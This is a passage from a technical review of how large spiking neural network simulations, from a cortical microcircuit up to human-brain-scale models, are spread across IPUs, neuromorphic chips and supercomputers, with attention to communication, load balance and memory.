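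Each row is a "source group" of about 4,800 neurons that may send spikes, and each column is a "target group" of about 210 neurons that may receive them. Every neuron belongs to one row and one column. A synapse from neuron A to neuron B is stored on the core where A's row meets B's column, so all of A's outgoing synapses are on the 368 cores of its row.

Suppose A fires. The simulation then goes through these steps:

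1. The cores in A's row gather their spikes into a short list. On average it contains only one or two.
2. Every core that stores synapses from that row receives the list, one core in each column.
3. Each of these cores looks up A's synapses, typically about ten, and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons at the right future time steps.
4. The cores in each column add up their results, so that every neuron has its total input before the next update.

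The last step is necessary because B may receive spikes from all 16 rows, and a different core handles each row. Each core keeps a private copy of the input buffers for the whole column, because cores writing to one shared list of inputs could interfere with each other. The program sums the copies afterwards.

A private copy holds one 4-byte value for each of 210 neurons at each of 60 future time steps, which takes about 50 kilobytes. Without the columns, each core would need a copy for the entire circuit, which would take 18.5 megabytes, almost 30 times the core's memory.

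Using 16 rows is a compromise. With fewer rows, each core has to search through more spikes and needs a larger lookup table. With more rows, there are more private copies to add up and the work is divided less evenly, which matters because the chips can't move on until the busiest thread has finished. An average thread handles 2.7 synaptic events in a step, but the busiest handles about 18 with 16 rows and 38 with 92 rows.

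Schöfmann and colleagues simulated 15 minutes of brain time with three random wirings. The four chips ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so a full day of brain time would take about an hour. The activity matched that of an established simulator in the standard tests. The FPGA cluster in *neuroAIx-Framework* set the previous record, about 20 times real time. The IPUs are only about 11% faster, but their program is easier to change. Recompiling it for a new neuron model takes seconds, while an FPGA system may need engineers to regenerate the circuit design.

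### Why eight chips were slower

Doubling the number of chips from four to eight lowered the best speed to 15.6 times real time. A step took 4.4 microseconds on four chips and 6.4 on eight. If all the work had divided perfectly, a step on eight chips would have taken 2.2 microseconds.

More chips could shorten the neuron updates, but these were already the smallest part of the running time. Schöfmann and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra time needed to communicate across more chips, which the machine has to do in every 0.1 ms step. Doubling the number of chips also doesn't halve the busiest thread's work, because random differences between threads matter more when each thread has fewer events.

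This result concerns strong scaling, where the problem stays the same size as chips are added. A circuit of 77,000 neurons is too small to make good use of eight IPUs, but a larger model could give each core more computation to do between exchanges. Schöfmann and colleagues expect extra chips to help more for models with neurons that need more computation or with more local activity, but they haven't yet tested this.

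### Scattered reads and conflicting writes

Delivering spikes is the slowest phase on the IPU, and often on ordinary computers too. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) studies this phase in the NEST simulator. The spikes arrive in no useful order, and for each one the program has to find the synapses in one part of memory and then the receiving neurons' input buffers in another. The processor can't easily predict these locations, so it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

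Larger networks make this worse. In a small network, a spike may have many targets on the same thread, with their synapses stored side by side. When there are far more threads than synapses per neuron, a spike usually has at most one target on any thread, so the program makes at least two scattered memory accesses to deliver a single synaptic event.

Shared memory doesn't remove these delays, and it adds the risk that two threads will change the same value at once. Suppose a neuron's input is 10, and two threads each add a spike to it, one worth 3 and the other worth 5. Both read 10. The first writes back 13, then the second writes 15. The total should be 18, so the input from the first spike is lost.

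Programmers have several ways to prevent this:

- **Locks.** A thread reserves the neuron's buffer, makes its change and releases it. Any other thread that needs the buffer has to wait. Reserving and releasing it can take longer than the addition itself.
- **Atomic operations.** The hardware reads, adds and writes the value as one indivisible step. This is usually faster than a lock, but threads that need the same value still have to take turns. The order of the additions can also vary, so rounding may give slightly different results each time.
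- **Private buffers.** Each thread adds to its own copy, and the program sums the copies later. No thread has to wait during delivery, but the copies take up memory and the summing takes time.
- **Partitioned writes.** Each neuron belongs to one thread, and only that thread may change its input. This avoids both conflicts and copies, but the program has to get each spike to the right thread.

Private buffers can add a lot of work. The microcircuit has about 96,000 synaptic events per time step. If 128 threads on a server each kept a copy of every neuron's input, the program would combine 128 × 77,169 values, almost 10 million, in every step. With 16 copies, the IPU program combines 1.2 million. That is still 13 times the number of events, but only 35 values per thread, and the chip can read them in order. Within each core, the IPU program uses partitioned writes, with each of the six threads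 handling a fixed share of the column's neurons.

NEST relies on partitioned writes. In its older version, every thread read the whole list of incoming spikes and skipped those meant for other threads, so adding threads added wasted checks. Pronold and colleagues gave each thread an equal part of the list to sort by destination, after which each thread delivered only the spikes for its own neurons. The program reads each spike only twice, however many threads it uses. The change halved the number of instructions in the delivery phase and cut total simulation time by up to 40%.

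Because each thread changes only its own neurons, the threads use shared memory almost as if it were distributed. It is convenient within a node because all the threads can read the same list of spikes without copying it, but an emulation could do without shared memory.

### What purpose-built chips gain and give up

Each SpiNNaker chip has 18 small cores, each with 64 kilobytes of its own data memory, and the cores share another 128 megabytes. Chips do not share memory with each other. They communicate by sending small packets through routers designed to copy one spike to many destinations.

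The system's designers expected time steps of 1 ms and about a tenth as many synapses per neuron as the microcircuit has. In the slow run of 2018, each core both updated its neurons and processed their incoming spikes, and couldn't keep up. Rhodes and colleagues divided these jobs among small groups of cores. In each group, one core updated 64 neurons, two handled excitatory spikes, one handled inhibitory spikes, and another could generate the background input. The cores passed their results through the chip's shared memory.

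These cores specialise by task, but their hardware is identical and no core corresponds to a brain area. This arrangement made SpiNNaker the first machine to run the circuit in real time. To stay on schedule, it discarded any spikes it hadn't processed by the end of a step. It lost about 3% of synaptic events with constant background current and under 1% with random background spikes, but the overall activity matched the reference. Rhodes and colleagues suspect that the loss was higher with constant current because they had fitted more teams onto each chip, and the teams competed for the shared memory.

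The newer SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 cores. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that it can simulate over 150,000 neurons and process more than 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, with time steps of 1 ms. The microcircuit has fewer neurons and fewer synaptic events a second, but it wouldn't fit on one chip with the software they describe, which keeps all the synapses in the cores' own memories. Those memories total about 19 megabytes, and the circuit needs 1.2 gigabytes at 4 bytes per synapse. Each chip can have up to 8 gigabytes of external memory, but the software for spiking networks can't use it yet.

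SpiNNaker2 can be very fast when a network fits on it. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single chip took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, about 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or graphics card. The networks were small, which probably helped, because the fixed overhead of starting each step takes up much of a graphics card's time when there is little to calculate.

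*Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes plans for a SpiNNaker2 machine with 70,000 chips. At the rates Scholze and colleagues report, it could process about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, enough for a human brain in which each neuron spikes once a second. But it would have room for only 10.5 billion neurons. Its on-chip memory would hold about 1.4 terabytes, and the synapses in the earlier example need 700 terabytes, so it would depend on slower external memory.

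Intel's Loihi 2 chip has special circuits for spiking neurons and synapses. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the scanned wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain onto 12 of these chips. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and they merged the synapses into 15 million connections. They report that the model ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and that the advantage was bigger when fewer neurons were active.

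The fly's real wiring was hard to divide among cores because most neurons have modest numbers of connections, but one receives input from 10,356 others. If every core had the same number of neurons, some would run out of memory while others were nearly empty. Wang and colleagues therefore assigned neurons to cores according to the memory their connections needed.

They also had to compress the connections. If several neurons affect the same target with equal strength, Loihi 2 can store one entry for all of them. The team limited strengths to whole numbers between −256 and 255, although those in the original model ranged from −2,405 to 1,897. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. The method works only if the strengths never change, so it would not suit an emulation that learns. When the team stored every connection separately, they needed 20 chips and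 had to limit each neuron to 4,096 inputs.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) calls the fly result strong evidence that such hardware is becoming capable of realistic simulations of whole wiring maps. But neurons in the fly model average about 107 connections each, compared with 3,880 in the microcircuit. At the same number of connections per chip, the microcircuit would need about 240 chips, though it has half as many neurons.

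BrainScaleS differs most from an ordinary computer. Its neurons are analog circuits whose voltages follow equations similar to those of real neurons but change 10,000 times faster. Each simulated neuron has its own hardware, as in a brain. One BrainScaleS-1 module, the size of a silicon wafer, has 43 million synapses, so it could run only a reduced version of the microcircuit, which also used a different synapse model. It used at most 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full circuit would need over 2,000 of the newer BrainScaleS-2 chips.

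Joining many such modules at their natural speed would be difficult. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain becomes 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only 2 metres through optical fibre in that time. An analog circuit can't pause for a late spike as a digital simulator can, because its voltages keep changing.

Electronics are so much faster than cells that one circuit can serve many neurons in turn, so giving each neuron its own circuit isn't necessarily an advantage. Senk and colleagues argue that purpose-built systems justify their cost only if they beat mass-produced processors running the best software. SpiNNaker and the FPGA cluster each did when their results came out, but a chip made for machine learning now holds the record for the full circuit. That chip's flexibility is also an advantage, since nobody yet knows how detailed an emulation's neurons must be.

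### From one circuit to a whole brain

If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses, it has as many as

10¹⁴ / (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 330,000 microcircuits

At four IPUs per circuit, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million IPUs, and one with a quadrillion synapses would need about 13 million. At the power measured in the benchmark, 1.3 million IPUs would use about 95 megawatts, not counting the host computers or the network.

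This is only a rough bound, because it treats the brain as a pile of separate circuits. It could be too high, since the synapses in the earlier example would fit on about 780,000 IPUs if nothing else took up space. But the published program would need far more than 1.3 million. Besides the synapses, each core stores a lookup table with 14 bytes for every neuron in its row and buffers with 240 bytes for every neuron in its column. For N neurons, with n on each core and G rows, these take up

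14N/G + 240nG bytes

For the microcircuit, the total is smallest, at 117 kilobytes per core, with about 18 rows, close to the 16 that worked best. This minimum memory grows with the square root of the number of neurons. In a single network 330,000 times larger, it would be about 67 megabytes per core, more than a hundred times what an IPU core has. Designers could avoid most of this memory use by storing table entries only for neurons that have targets on the core, and by keeping neurons that connect to one another close together.

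A machine with 1.3 million chips would not necessarily run 22.7 times faster than real time, because going from four chips to eight already slowed the simulation. A machine with slower but larger memories needs far fewer processors. The earlier example needed only about 22,000 processors, with 32 gigabytes each, to hold the same number of synapses.

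## Experiments that assign brain areas to groups of processors

The microcircuit benchmark covers only one brain area, so Lober and colleagues used a larger model to test whether each area should have its own processors. The model represents one square millimetre of each of 32 areas of macaque visual cortex. Each area is a version of the Potjans–Diesmann microcircuit, with its own neuron densities and connection probabilities based on experimental data. An average area has 130,000 neurons, so the model has a little over 4 million. About a third of the synapses connect neurons in different areas.

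### Dealing the neurons out

The conventional method, which the NEST simulator uses, numbers the neurons and assigns them in order, one to each process in turn. Similar neurons usually have consecutive numbers, so every process gets nearly the same share of each population in each area. If one area becomes very active, all the processes get slightly more work and none finishes much later than the others.

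But this method also separates neighbouring neurons. With 32 processes, two connected neurons in the same area have a 97% chance of being on different processes, and a signal between them may take only 0.1 ms. All 32 processes therefore have to exchange spikes every 0.1 ms, or 10,000 times for each second of brain time, even if signals between areas take much longer.

### Waiting for the slowest node

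Lober and colleagues first ran the macaque model on 16 to 128 nodes of SuperMUC-NG, a supercomputer near Munich. Adding nodes reduced the time spent updating neurons and delivering spikes, but communication became the main bottleneck. To find out why, the team timed messages of the same size without running a simulation. These messages took far less time than communication during the simulations, so neither bandwidth nor latency could explain most of the communication time.

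Most of the communication time was spent waiting. The processes exchange spikes in one collective operation, which can't start until the slowest process has finished its cycle. The team measured the wait by adding a barrier, a point in the program that no process can pass until all have reached it, just before each exchange. Cremonesi and Schürmann had predicted that latency would be the main limit on large clusters. That may still be true of much bigger machines, but a prediction that assumes all processes are equally fast will leave out the waiting.

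Exchanging spikes less often can reduce waiting even if the processes have the same amount of work to do. Suppose one process takes 1 ms for its first cycle and 3 ms for its second, while another takes 3 ms and then 1 ms. If they exchange spikes after each cycle, the two cycles take 3 + 3 = 6 ms. If they exchange spikes only after the second, both finish in 4 ms and neither waits. But if one process always takes 1 ms and the other always takes 3 ms, the total is 6 ms either way.

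### Global exchange every tenth cycle

To synchronise less often, Lober and colleagues gave each area its own process and each process its own node. Short delays within an area then no longer affect the other nodes. The possible saving depends on the ratio

D = (minimum delay between areas) / (minimum delay overall)

In the main example, the minimum delay is 1.0 ms between areas and 0.1 ms overall, so D = 10. Each process still runs in cycles of 0.1 ms and passes spikes among its own neurons after every cycle. It exchanges spikes with the other processes only after every tenth cycle, so a second of brain time needs 1,000 global exchanges instead of 10,000.

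Suppose a neuron fires at 0.3 ms. It has one target in its own area, with a delay of 0.1 ms, and another in a different area, with a delay of 1.4 ms. The local target receives the spike at 0.4 ms. The process keeps the copy for the other area for 0.7 ms of simulated time, until the global exchange at 1.0 ms. That spike still takes effect at exactly the right time, 1.7 ms, as in the earlier example with four neurons.

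### How much waiting this should save

The team's statistical model treats the time a process needs for one cycle as a random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With M processes, the slowest takes on average

μ + ξσ

where ξ (xi) depends on M. If the times follow a normal distribution, ξ is about 1.8 for 16 processes and 2.6 for 128. With more processes, it is more likely that at least one will be unusually slow.

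If the processes synchronise after each of S cycles, the total time is

S(μ + ξσ) = Sμ + Sξσ

The second term is the waiting. If they synchronise after every D cycles, each block of cycles takes Dμ on average. Its standard deviation is only √D × σ, because slow and fast cycles partly cancel out. There are S/D blocks, so the total time is

(S/D)(Dμ + ξ√D σ) = Sμ + Sξσ/√D

The waiting therefore falls by a factor of √D. With D = 10, it falls by 68%. D = 4 would halve it, so the first increases in D reduce it most.

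This calculation assumes that a slow cycle doesn't make the next one more or less likely to be slow. If a process takes the same time for every cycle in a block, its delays add up instead of cancelling out, and synchronising less often doesn't reduce waiting. Real processes should fall between these two cases.

### Results with equal areas

Lober and colleagues tested the prediction with a simplified version of the macaque model. Every area had 130,000 neurons, and each neuron had 6,000 outgoing synapses, half of them to neurons in its own area. The neurons fired on a fixed schedule regardless of their inputs, so adding areas did not change their activity.

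With 16 areas on 16 nodes, the real-time factor was 9.4 under the conventional scheme and 8.5 under the new one. With 128 areas on 128 nodes, it was 22.7 and 15.7, a reduction in running time of about 30%. The parts of the program that deal with spikes gained by different amounts at 128 nodes:

| Part of the simulation | Predicted reduction | Measured reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the slowest node | 68% | 48% |
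| Exchanging data | about 85% | 76% |
| Delivering spikes | 37% fewer scattered memory reads | 25% |

The waiting fell by less than predicted because slow cycles tended to follow other slow cycles. Some processes were slower than others throughout, and some had slow spells lasting thousands of cycles. The team didn't find the cause of the slowest cycles, but it wasn't a change in brain activity, which is constant in this model.

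Exchanging data became faster even though each global exchange carried ten times as many spikes. The messages were so small that sending ten combined into one took much less time than sending them separately.

Delivery improved because fewer synapse reads go to a new place in memory. At 128 nodes with 48 threads each, the conventional scheme spreads a neuron's 6,000 targets over 6,144 threads, and by the team's formula, about 64% of reads go to a new place. When an area has its own node, a neuron's 3,000 local targets share 48 threads, or about 62 per thread. A thread has to find only the first of these, because the others are stored next to it. The 3,000 distant targets are still scattered, but the overall share of reads that go to a new place falls to 40%.

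This benefit doesn't depend on long delays. In a test with 64 areas, the new scheme was faster than the conventional one even with D = 1, when all the nodes exchanged spikes after every cycle. Raising D to 5 cut communication time sharply, raising it from 5 to 10 helped less, and raising it beyond 10 hardly helped.

At 128 nodes, the average cycle took 1.6 ms under the conventional scheme, excluding communication, or about 16 seconds for each second of brain time. The same work took 13 seconds under the new scheme. We therefore estimate that of the 7 seconds saved, about 3 came from faster delivery of spikes and 4 from faster communication.

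### Unequal areas

Real brain areas differ in size and activity, so the other nodes have to wait for the one with the most work. Varying the sizes of the areas in the simplified model slowed the simulation down. Varying their firing rates had only a moderate effect, but the simplified neurons take about the same time to update however often they fire, so this test probably understated the effect.

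The original macaque model has more realistic neurons and unequal areas. Its largest area, the primary visual cortex (V1), has 53% more neurons than average and produces about 68% more spikes. The team ran this model on 32 nodes in three ways: with the conventional scheme, with one area per node but a global exchange every 0.1 ms, and with the full new scheme.

Giving each area its own node sped up delivery even more than the theory predicted, because neurons in this model have more of their connections within their own area. But the nodes spent longer waiting for one another. Less frequent global exchanges reduced this waiting, but it was still longer than under the conventional scheme.

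The overall result depended on the computer. On SuperMUC-NG, which has 48 cores per node, the node simulating V1 took 24% longer per cycle than the average node, and the new scheme was about as fast as the conventional one. On JURECA-DC, a machine in Jülich with 128 newer cores per node, V1's node took only 7% longer than average, and the new scheme gave a net speed-up of 42%.

The waiting didn't fall, so the 42% must have come from the other parts of the cycle, including faster delivery and fewer, larger messages. The most realistic test therefore supports keeping connected neurons in the same memory, but it doesn't show that longer intervals between exchanges make up for an uneven division of work.

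The team also simulated only the model's calmer state, in which firing rates are low and stable. In its other state, which is more realistic in most respects, some areas produce bursts of synchronised spikes. If each area has its own node, one node has to handle an area's whole burst, whereas the conventional scheme spreads it over all the nodes. Lober and colleagues consider the bursts in the current model excessive, but they acknowledge that activity in the calmer state varies less than natural activity.

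### Grouping neurons by their connections

A program can also work out from the wiring which neurons to keep together, without knowing where the areas are. Fernandez-Musoles, Coca and Richmond (2019), in *Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability*, did this by treating each neuron and all its targets as one group. Their program looks for a division of the neurons that minimises

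sum over all neurons of (k − 1)

where k is the number of processes that hold the neuron or any of its targets. If a neuron has 100 targets on one other process, this counts as 1, not 100, because one message can carry the spike to all of them. The program also keeps the load balanced, estimating each neuron's workload from its number of incoming synapses. No process may have more than 0.1% above the average load.

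The team combined this with a different way of sending messages. In the standard method they used for comparison, each process first sends every other process a notice of whether to expect spikes. With 6,144 processes, that takes about 38 million notices per exchange, most of them unnecessary if few processes need to communicate. In the new method, processes send their spikes immediately and check for incoming ones until all processes have finished.

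Grouping the microcircuit's neurons meant that each process had to contact 20–25% fewer processes, but it didn't noticeably shorten the simulation. In the macaque model, the number of contacts fell by about 90%, and the simulation took up to 73% less time than with the conventional placement and the standard way of sending messages. On 3,072 processes, the share of time spent computing rose from 22% to 63%.

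The contrast suggests that the method needs a network that has distinct groups of neurons to find. The microcircuit is wired randomly, so it has few good places to divide it, while the macaque model has 32 densely connected areas. The areas therefore matter to performance, but a designer doesn't have to label them or match each one to a node.

The 73% figure isn't directly comparable with the gains Lober and colleagues measured, because it combines better placement with better messaging, and the processes still exchanged spikes every 0.1 ms. Fernandez-Musoles and colleagues shrank the macaque model to 16% of its size, which left each neuron with about 940 synapses instead of nearly 6,000. A neuron with fewer targets sends its spikes to fewer processes, so the full model might benefit less.

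Calculating how to divide the neurons among processes also takes time. With 6,144 processes, simulating 350 ms of brain time recovered over 90% of the extra preparation time, so longer runs would save time overall. But the network had 620 million synapses, and a human brain has at least 100,000 times as many. Assigning neurons by area avoids this calculation because the brain map already supplies the groups.

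### Running ahead and correcting mistakes

*OACM* (Optimistic Asynchronous Communication Model) describes a way to synchronise less often without depending on the minimum delay. It is "optimistic" because a process carries on without waiting for spikes that may still be on their way. If a spike arrives too late, the process goes back and corrects its calculation.

Suppose a process has reached step 50 when it receives a spike that should have affected neuron C at step 47. It restores C's saved state from step 46, adds the missing input, and recalculates C from step 47 onwards. If C originally fired at step 49 but no longer does, the process sends an "anti-spike", which cancels the earlier spike at its targets. If C now fires at a step when it didn't before, the process sends a new spike. These messages may also arrive late and cause further corrections elsewhere.

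The program limits such chains by synchronising all the processes every 20 steps, or 2 ms of brain time. It saves each neuron's recent states separately, so it can recalculate one neuron without repeating the work for its neighbours. This is efficient only if late spikes are rare. Windows longer than 20 steps caused many more corrections and didn't make the simulation faster.

The program also assigns more processes to brain areas that require more computation, which avoids some of the imbalance that slowed the macaque simulations. It places processes that exchange many spikes near each other in the computer's network.

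The test model represented the cortex of a marmoset, a small monkey, with 116 areas, 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. The researchers built their program on CORTEX, a large-scale simulator, and it ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the original. The advantage was greatest at 116 nodes and smaller at 174. On 174 nodes, communication and waiting took more than 70% of CORTEX's running time. To simulate 1.5 seconds of brain time, the new program took 18 seconds on 58 nodes and 13 seconds on 174, so tripling the nodes made it only about 1.4 times as fast.

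NEST took 295 seconds on 174 nodes, 22.6 times as long as the new program. This is weak evidence about the value of assigning areas to processors, because the two programs differ in many other ways and NEST became slower as the number of nodes increased. Even the comparison with CORTEX doesn't isolate the effect of assigning areas, since *OACM* reports only the combined effect of its changes. On the microcircuit, which has no separate areas, the new program was at most 1.1 times as fast as CORTEX, and its speed relative to CORTEX fell as the number of nodes grew.

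### Areas that need many nodes

Each area in the macaque model fits on one node because the model includes only one square millimetre of it. In the earlier example, a whole human brain needed 22,000 processors for memory alone, which is about 220 per area if they are divided evenly among about a hundred areas.

Lober and colleagues propose giving each area a group of nodes, with more nodes for larger areas. Nodes would exchange spikes within their group every 0.1 ms and between groups every 1 ms. The Digital Brain, a human-scale simulation on graphics processors, also routes its messages at two levels. Lober's groups would rebalance the work between areas of different sizes, but the 220 processors in each group would again have to wait for the slowest one in every cycle.

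In the statistical model, the slowest of 22,000 processors is on average about 4.0 standard deviations slower than the mean, and the slowest of 220 is about 2.8. Grouping the processors by area would therefore reduce the waiting by roughly 30% at most, and by less once the waits between groups are counted. That is much less than the 68% predicted when each area fits on a single node, although the machine would still save time by sending fewer messages across the whole network.

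### Whether the model stays the same

Moving neurons to different processors doesn't change the equations, the wiring or the delays, so an emulation could ignore brain areas when assigning neurons to processors and still run, though perhaps more slowly. Lober and colleagues gained a speed-up of at most around 40% by assigning brain areas to groups of processors.

Rounding may still differ if a neuron's inputs arrive in a different order, and in a chaotic network that can eventually change the timing of individual spikes. Correcting late spikes can have the same effect, because adding a number and later subtracting it doesn't always restore the exact original value. *OACM* checked its program's output only on the microcircuit, where firing rates and patterns of spikes closely matched CORTEX's. These checks are reasonable for a statistical model, but an emulation that learns would need more.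 The program saves the states of neurons, and to support learning it would also have to save and restore any synapses that had changed since the missed spike.

Setting a minimum delay between areas is a bigger change because it alters the model itself. The original macaque model has no such minimum, and about 16% of its connections between areas have delays below 2 ms. Lober and colleagues, citing a 2025 master's thesis, report that the limits they used had no noticeable effect on the network's activity. Their simplified model can't test this, because its neurons fire at times that don't depend on their inputs, so changing the delays would have no effect on when they fire.

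An emulation, especially one that learns, could keep the scanned brain's true delays, though the gain would be smaller. If the shortest delay between areas were 0.3 ms, D would be 3, and the statistical model would still predict up to 42% less waiting with one area per node. The emulation could also use a separate interval for each pair of processes, a method that Fernandez-Musoles and colleagues trace to a 1998 simulator called SPLIT. Neighbouring areas with fast connections could then exchange spikes often, and distant areas less often. Rollback would also work with the original delays, but it would require storing each neuron's recent states and repeating some calculations.

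## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

The macaque model has about 4 million neurons, roughly one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Several teams have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. The figures below for Compass and the cerebellum come from a survey of earlier large simulations in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

| Simulation | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
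|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's run | 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Compass | 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Cerebellum | 2021 | 68 billion | not listed | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 416 |
| Digital Brain | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | brain time not stated |

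The machines can't be ranked by their real-time factors, because the models differ in wiring, firing rates and time steps. For example, Compass and the Digital Brain use steps of 1 ms, while the cerebellum model uses steps of 0.1 ms.

All five simulations ran on many processors at once, and none of the processors were built specifically for neural simulation. Compass is the closest to an exception, because IBM wrote it to simulate networks of its TrueNorth neural chips. This run simulated 256 million TrueNorth cores, but on an ordinary supercomputer.

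The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a simulation is. On the K computer, a model of cortex with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses used 63,504 nodes and had a real-time factor of 322. The cerebellum model had 11 times as many neurons on only 1.3 times as many nodes. Granule cells have so few inputs that a simulated cerebellum needs far less memory per neuron than a simulated cortex. The cerebellum's circuit also repeats in regular layers, so the simulator can give each process one compact patch of tissue. According to Lu and colleagues, a cerebellum model with a billion neurons ran in real time on 1,280 processors in 2019, using steps of 1 ms.

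### The Digital Brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Lu, Du and colleagues modelled all the main parts of the brain together. They scanned the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author, and divided its grey matter into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, each 3 millimetres wide. They gave each voxel a number of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons proportional to its grey matter. They set the strength of the connections between voxels using diffusion MRI, which detects the direction in which water moves along nerve fibres.

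Neurons in the cortex averaged about 1,000 inputs each, and those in the cerebellum about 100. Multiplying these figures by the numbers of neurons gives about 24 trillion connections, half the published 47.8 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the team counted each connection twice, because every excitatory or inhibitory connection in the model acts through two types of receptor. The GPUs had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, which allows about 9 bytes per connection for 24 trillion connections, but fewer than 5 for 47.8 trillion.

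The team used an algorithm to assign voxels to GPUs rather than giving each brain area its own hardware. The algorithm put voxels that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, while keeping each GPU's load within its memory and evening out the traffic. This cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half, compared with filling the GPUs one after another.

Lu and colleagues also reduced the number of separate messages by sorting the GPUs into groups. Starting a message takes time however little it contains, and thousands of GPUs sending directly to thousands of others would congest the network. GPUs in the same group send to each other directly, but a spike for another group goes first to a "bridge" GPU in the sender's own group, which passes it on. If 14,012 GPUs formed about 118 groups of 118, and each GPU acted as the bridge to one other group, each would need direct links to about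 235 GPUs instead of 14,011.

Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The running time less than doubled while the number of spikes more than quadrupled. If running time rises linearly with the firing rate, nearly 50 of the 65 seconds would remain even if no neuron fired. The machine would spend that time on work it has to do in every step, such as updating neurons and coordinating the GPUs.

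Each 1 ms step of simulated time took about 65 ms to run at the lowest firing rate. A message crosses a supercomputer's network in microseconds, so latency alone can't explain this. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to the volume of spike traffic and scattered memory reads, and note that all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest one. The model leaves out synaptic delays, so a spike takes no longer to cross the brain than to reach a neighbouring neuron. This makes the program simpler, but it also means the program can't delay sending spikes until the network is less busy.

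*Digital Twin Brain* tests how wiring affects speed by comparing three networks of 15 billion neurons on 1,000 GPUs. Two had brain-like wiring, one with the improved placement and one without it. In the third, each voxel connected to only two neighbours, and this network was clearly the fastest. Human-scale tests with simple, regular wiring may therefore understate how hard it would be to simulate a scanned brain.

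### CerebroSim's model and machine

CerebroSim, the simulator Feng and colleagues built for LineShine, simulates as many neurons as the Digital Brain and at least twice as many synapses. Its model also comes from MRI scans and uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but its connections have delays. The model has about 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels of cortex and 70 billion in 1,536 voxels in the rest of the brain.

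The largest run used 18,432 nodes with 608 cores each, or 11.2 million cores. There were as many nodes as cortical voxels, which suggests that each node simulated one of those voxels and a share of the rest of the brain, but Feng and colleagues don't explicitly say how they divided the brain among the nodes. That arrangement would give every node a similar mixture of cortex and cerebellum, which would help to balance the load.

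Each node ran 16 processes, for a total of 294,912. A process used 38 cores to simulate about 290,000 neurons with 340 million synapses. Each node had 64 gigabytes of very fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory.

The machine sustained 24.44 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about 1% of its theoretical peak. That is normal for this kind of work, because memory access limits the speed more than arithmetic does.

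### Forwarding spikes through relays

A process in CerebroSim sends its spikes to 18,984 others on average, and the busiest sends to 91,856. The average message is 357 bytes, but LineShine's network, like most, reaches full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. The team estimates that sending the messages separately would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. The network would also have to deliver 5.6 billion messages if every process sent one to each of its destinations.

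The program therefore arranges the processes in a virtual grid and forwards messages along it. Suppose the grid measures 64 by 64 by 72, which gives 294,912 positions. Each process sends messages directly only to the 197 others whose positions differ from its own in a single coordinate. A spike going from (3, 10, 20) to (50, 7, 61) might pass through (50, 10, 20) and (50, 7, 20), changing one coordinate at each step.

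All spikes with the same next hop travel in one packet, even if their final destinations differ. Each relay opens the packet, keeps the spikes meant for its own neurons and repacks the rest. The spikes take a longer route, but the network carries far fewer packets, each larger. The Digital Brain makes a similar tradeoff with its bridge GPUs, but allows only one relay.

Delays make this more effective, because CerebroSim can send less urgent spikes early, when the network has spare capacity. The receiving process holds them until they are due.

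Feng and colleagues compared this method with a standard routine that sends every spike to every process. The new method made the whole program 59% to 262% faster. Some of the gain comes from faster communication, and some from having fewer unwanted spikes to discard on arrival.

Three-dimensional grids performed 10% to 94% better than the alternatives in tests that imitated the simulator's traffic on 144, 576 and 2,304 nodes. Adding dimensions reduces how many partners each process has to contact but increases how many hops the spikes need.

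### Delivering spikes without conflicts

In CerebroSim, each thread within a process changes only its own neurons, which prevents conflicts between threads. Every thread checks the whole list of incoming spikes, as in the older version of NEST.

CerebroSim performs the extra checks because they need no additional memory. It also receives fewer irrelevant spikes, since the relays deliver spikes only where they are needed.

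The method made the simulation run faster on 144, 288 and 576 nodes. At 144 nodes, the time spent on everything other than delivery fell from 66.1 to 45.9 seconds, which Feng and colleagues attribute to better load balance and less waiting. They say delivery time fell by more, but show this only in a chart. Keeping both the synapses and their index in the fast memory sped up delivery further.

### A smaller index

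Each process also needs an index to its synapses. In the older version of NEST, this index covered every neuron in the network, which wasted memory. At 8 bytes per entry, such an index for 86 billion neurons would take up 688 gigabytes in every process, while each process on LineShine has about 36 gigabytes of memory.

In CerebroSim, each process keeps index entries only for neurons that have at least one target on that process. A process with 340 million synapses can't receive input from more than 340 million neurons, so its index has at most 0.4% as many entries as the full one. In a test on 144 nodes, covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, the smaller index reduced total memory use to 65% of the original. The saving should be greater for a whole brain, because the old index grows with the size of the network.

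### How well CerebroSim scales

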